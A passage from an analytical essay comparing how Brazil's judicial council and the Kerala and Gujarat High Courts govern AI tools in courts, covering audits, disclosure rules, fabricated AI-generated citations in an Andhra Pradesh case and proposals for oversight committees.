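Two months later Rodrigo Badaró, a lawyer on the council who was about to become the committee's president, put the number at 174, according to Correio Braziliense's *'Sem cuidados, não teremos Justiça', diz conselheiro do CNJ sobre IA* (2026). The two figures probably count different things, since the courts are unlikely to have registered more than a hundred projects over the summer holidays. A public register should make this easy to check.

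There is little sign that anyone had audited the tools. The survey reports whether an auditor could see the source code, but not how many audits took place. For 95 projects, only people inside the court could see the code. Courts published performance reports for 13 projects and had none for 70. They had completed two impact assessments. Some of this was still allowed, because courts had a year, until March 2026, to adapt existing tools, but 92 of the projects were already in regular use.

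Courts had updated 112 of the projects at least once, though the survey does not show whether any update corrected a fault. They had discontinued only one, a successful trial project in Rio de Janeiro that the court merged into a larger system. The survey cites this single closure as evidence that the projects are sustainable, but it could equally mean that nobody was looking for reasons to close one.

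The committee had also had little time. It first met on 30 September 2025, more than six months after the resolution, according to the CNJ's *Ata n. 2349177* (2025). The CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025) records that in November the committee considered a request to share the courts' tools with lawyers and decided to reply that it was still taking stock of the systems. The committee has since planned a new version of Sinapses that courts would update continuously, which would be better than an annual questionnaire.

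The clearest case of the council stopping something came in May 2026, when the full council confirmed the suspension of a competition to recruit judges in the state of Ceará because it suspected that AI had marked the written papers. Diário do Nordeste's *CNJ suspende concurso para juiz no Ceará* reports that a candidate had complained about the marking criteria and that a member of the council found suspiciously many identical marks. The council gave the court 15 days to explain and asked the committee for a technical opinion.

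Litigants are less able to complain than that candidate, who at least had a marking scheme to examine. Under the resolution, a judge who drafts a ruling with generative AI may choose whether to mention it, but the court's internal system must record the use automatically. A 2026 amendment kept both rules, according to *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026). Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to council figures reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026).

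The internal record could still help an auditor, if it exists. At the December 2025 meeting, the committee heard that 28% of courts did not automatically log the use of AI in rulings and that 20% reported the use of personal accounts. A judge's private chatbot account is outside the court's systems, so the court depends on the judge to report using it.

### Kerala and Gujarat

India has no equivalent national resolution. Each High Court supervises the lower courts in its territory and can write its own policy. The pressure to use AI is strong, since more than 50 million cases are pending, according to The Leaflet's *What is the Kerala HC's new AI policy all about?*

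The High Court of Kerala issued India's first policy on AI use in courts in July 2025. It forbids judges to use AI to reach findings, reliefs, orders or judgments "under any circumstances" (Bar and Bench, *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*). Judges and staff may use only tools approved by the High Court or the Supreme Court, and only for non-judicial work (BOOM, *AI Can Assist, Not Decide*). Courts must keep what Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025) describes as detailed audit logs, which record each use, the tool and how somebody verified the output. Anyone who breaks the rules can face penalties (Telangana Today, *AI tools not for decision making*, 2025).

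The Kerala High Court's policy covers the district courts but not the High Court itself. A judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court had earlier consulted ChatGPT in a bail case, which SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) calls ad hoc experimentation. The policy would not apply if a Kerala High Court judge did the same.

Gujarat's 2026 policy is somewhat more permissive. It bans AI for drafting orders and for sentencing, but allows it for administration, research and "support in drafting". In practice, it will be hard to distinguish drafting an order from supporting its drafting. If a judge asks a chatbot to improve the wording of a finished paragraph, for example, it may slightly change the meaning. Both policies require a human to make the decision.

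Two researchers on courts and technology, writing in the Deccan Herald, praised the intent of Gujarat's policy but asked who would choose the tools and make sure they worked as promised. They pointed out that many products add only a thin layer to a commercial language model, so a court may be unable to trace the data behind them. A model trained on little Indian case law could be useless in an Indian court and might reproduce caste bias.

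Kerala's approval rule partly addresses them by specifying who approves a tool. But approval protects litigants only if somebody has first tested the tool on realistic cases.

### Misconduct in Andhra Pradesh

In February 2026 the Supreme Court of India took up a property dispute from Andhra Pradesh in which a trial judge had rejected one side's objections by citing nonexistent judgments that an AI tool had produced. The state's High Court had let the order stand because it thought the judge had acted in good faith and applied the right legal principle. The Supreme Court said that a decision based on fake judgments would be misconduct, not merely an error, and asked the government's senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India to respond.

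The Supreme Court was right to treat the citations as a problem in themselves, as Judge Opperman later did in the South African case *FJL v TGO*. The High Court's reasoning still has some merit, since a bad citation does not make a correct order wrong.

Calling it misconduct gives judges a strong reason to look up every case, but also a reason to hide their use of AI. Kerala's policy has the same problem, because the log a judge must keep could become evidence against that judge. Brazil handles this better on paper. Its courts must report harmful incidents within 72 hours to the committee, which monitors but doesn't discipline anyone. The council keeps its separate power to punish.

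### A rule for the judge or a body for the tool

Suppose 200 judges use the same summarising tool, each for 100 cases a year, and one summary in 100 leaves out a witness's retraction. Each judge will see about one such omission a year. Under a rule that only requires judges to check the output, a careful judge will correct the summary but have no reason to suspect that the tool is faulty. If judges catch 60% of the omissions and report them to one body, that body will receive about 120 reports. It can then order a correction to the tool that helps everyone, including litigants whose judges missed the omissions.

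Such a body needs the reports, people who can analyse them and the power to act on what they find. Brazil's committee has most of the powers it needs, but in late 2025 it lacked much of the information. Kerala requires logs, which could provide such information if someone were assigned to compare them.

However, a body that tests official tools can do little about a judge who uses a public chatbot at home, so it does not replace rules for judges. Someone had to look up the precedents in the Brazilian inquiry and the Andhra Pradesh case to find that they were false, and testing approved software would probably not have caught them.

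In the Deccan Herald, researchers propose that each High Court and the Supreme Court of India set up a committee responsible for each tool from the first idea through performance monitoring. Judges would sit on it with technologists, data protection experts and ethicists, supported by permanent technical staff. Litigants would learn which tool a court was using and at what stage, and could opt out or complain.

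Brazil's committee is the nearest existing model, and it shows that who can vote matters more than who is a member. Its civil society members should preferably be experts in fields such as AI or human rights, but they cannot vote, so the judges and council staff could approve a chatbot over their objections. Keeping the vote with the judiciary can be defended as protecting its independence, but the committee could then at least publish the objections. Its rules provide for publishing minutes, which is more than England's steering group is known to do. The minutes for November and December 2025 record the committee's conclusions but not who disagreed.
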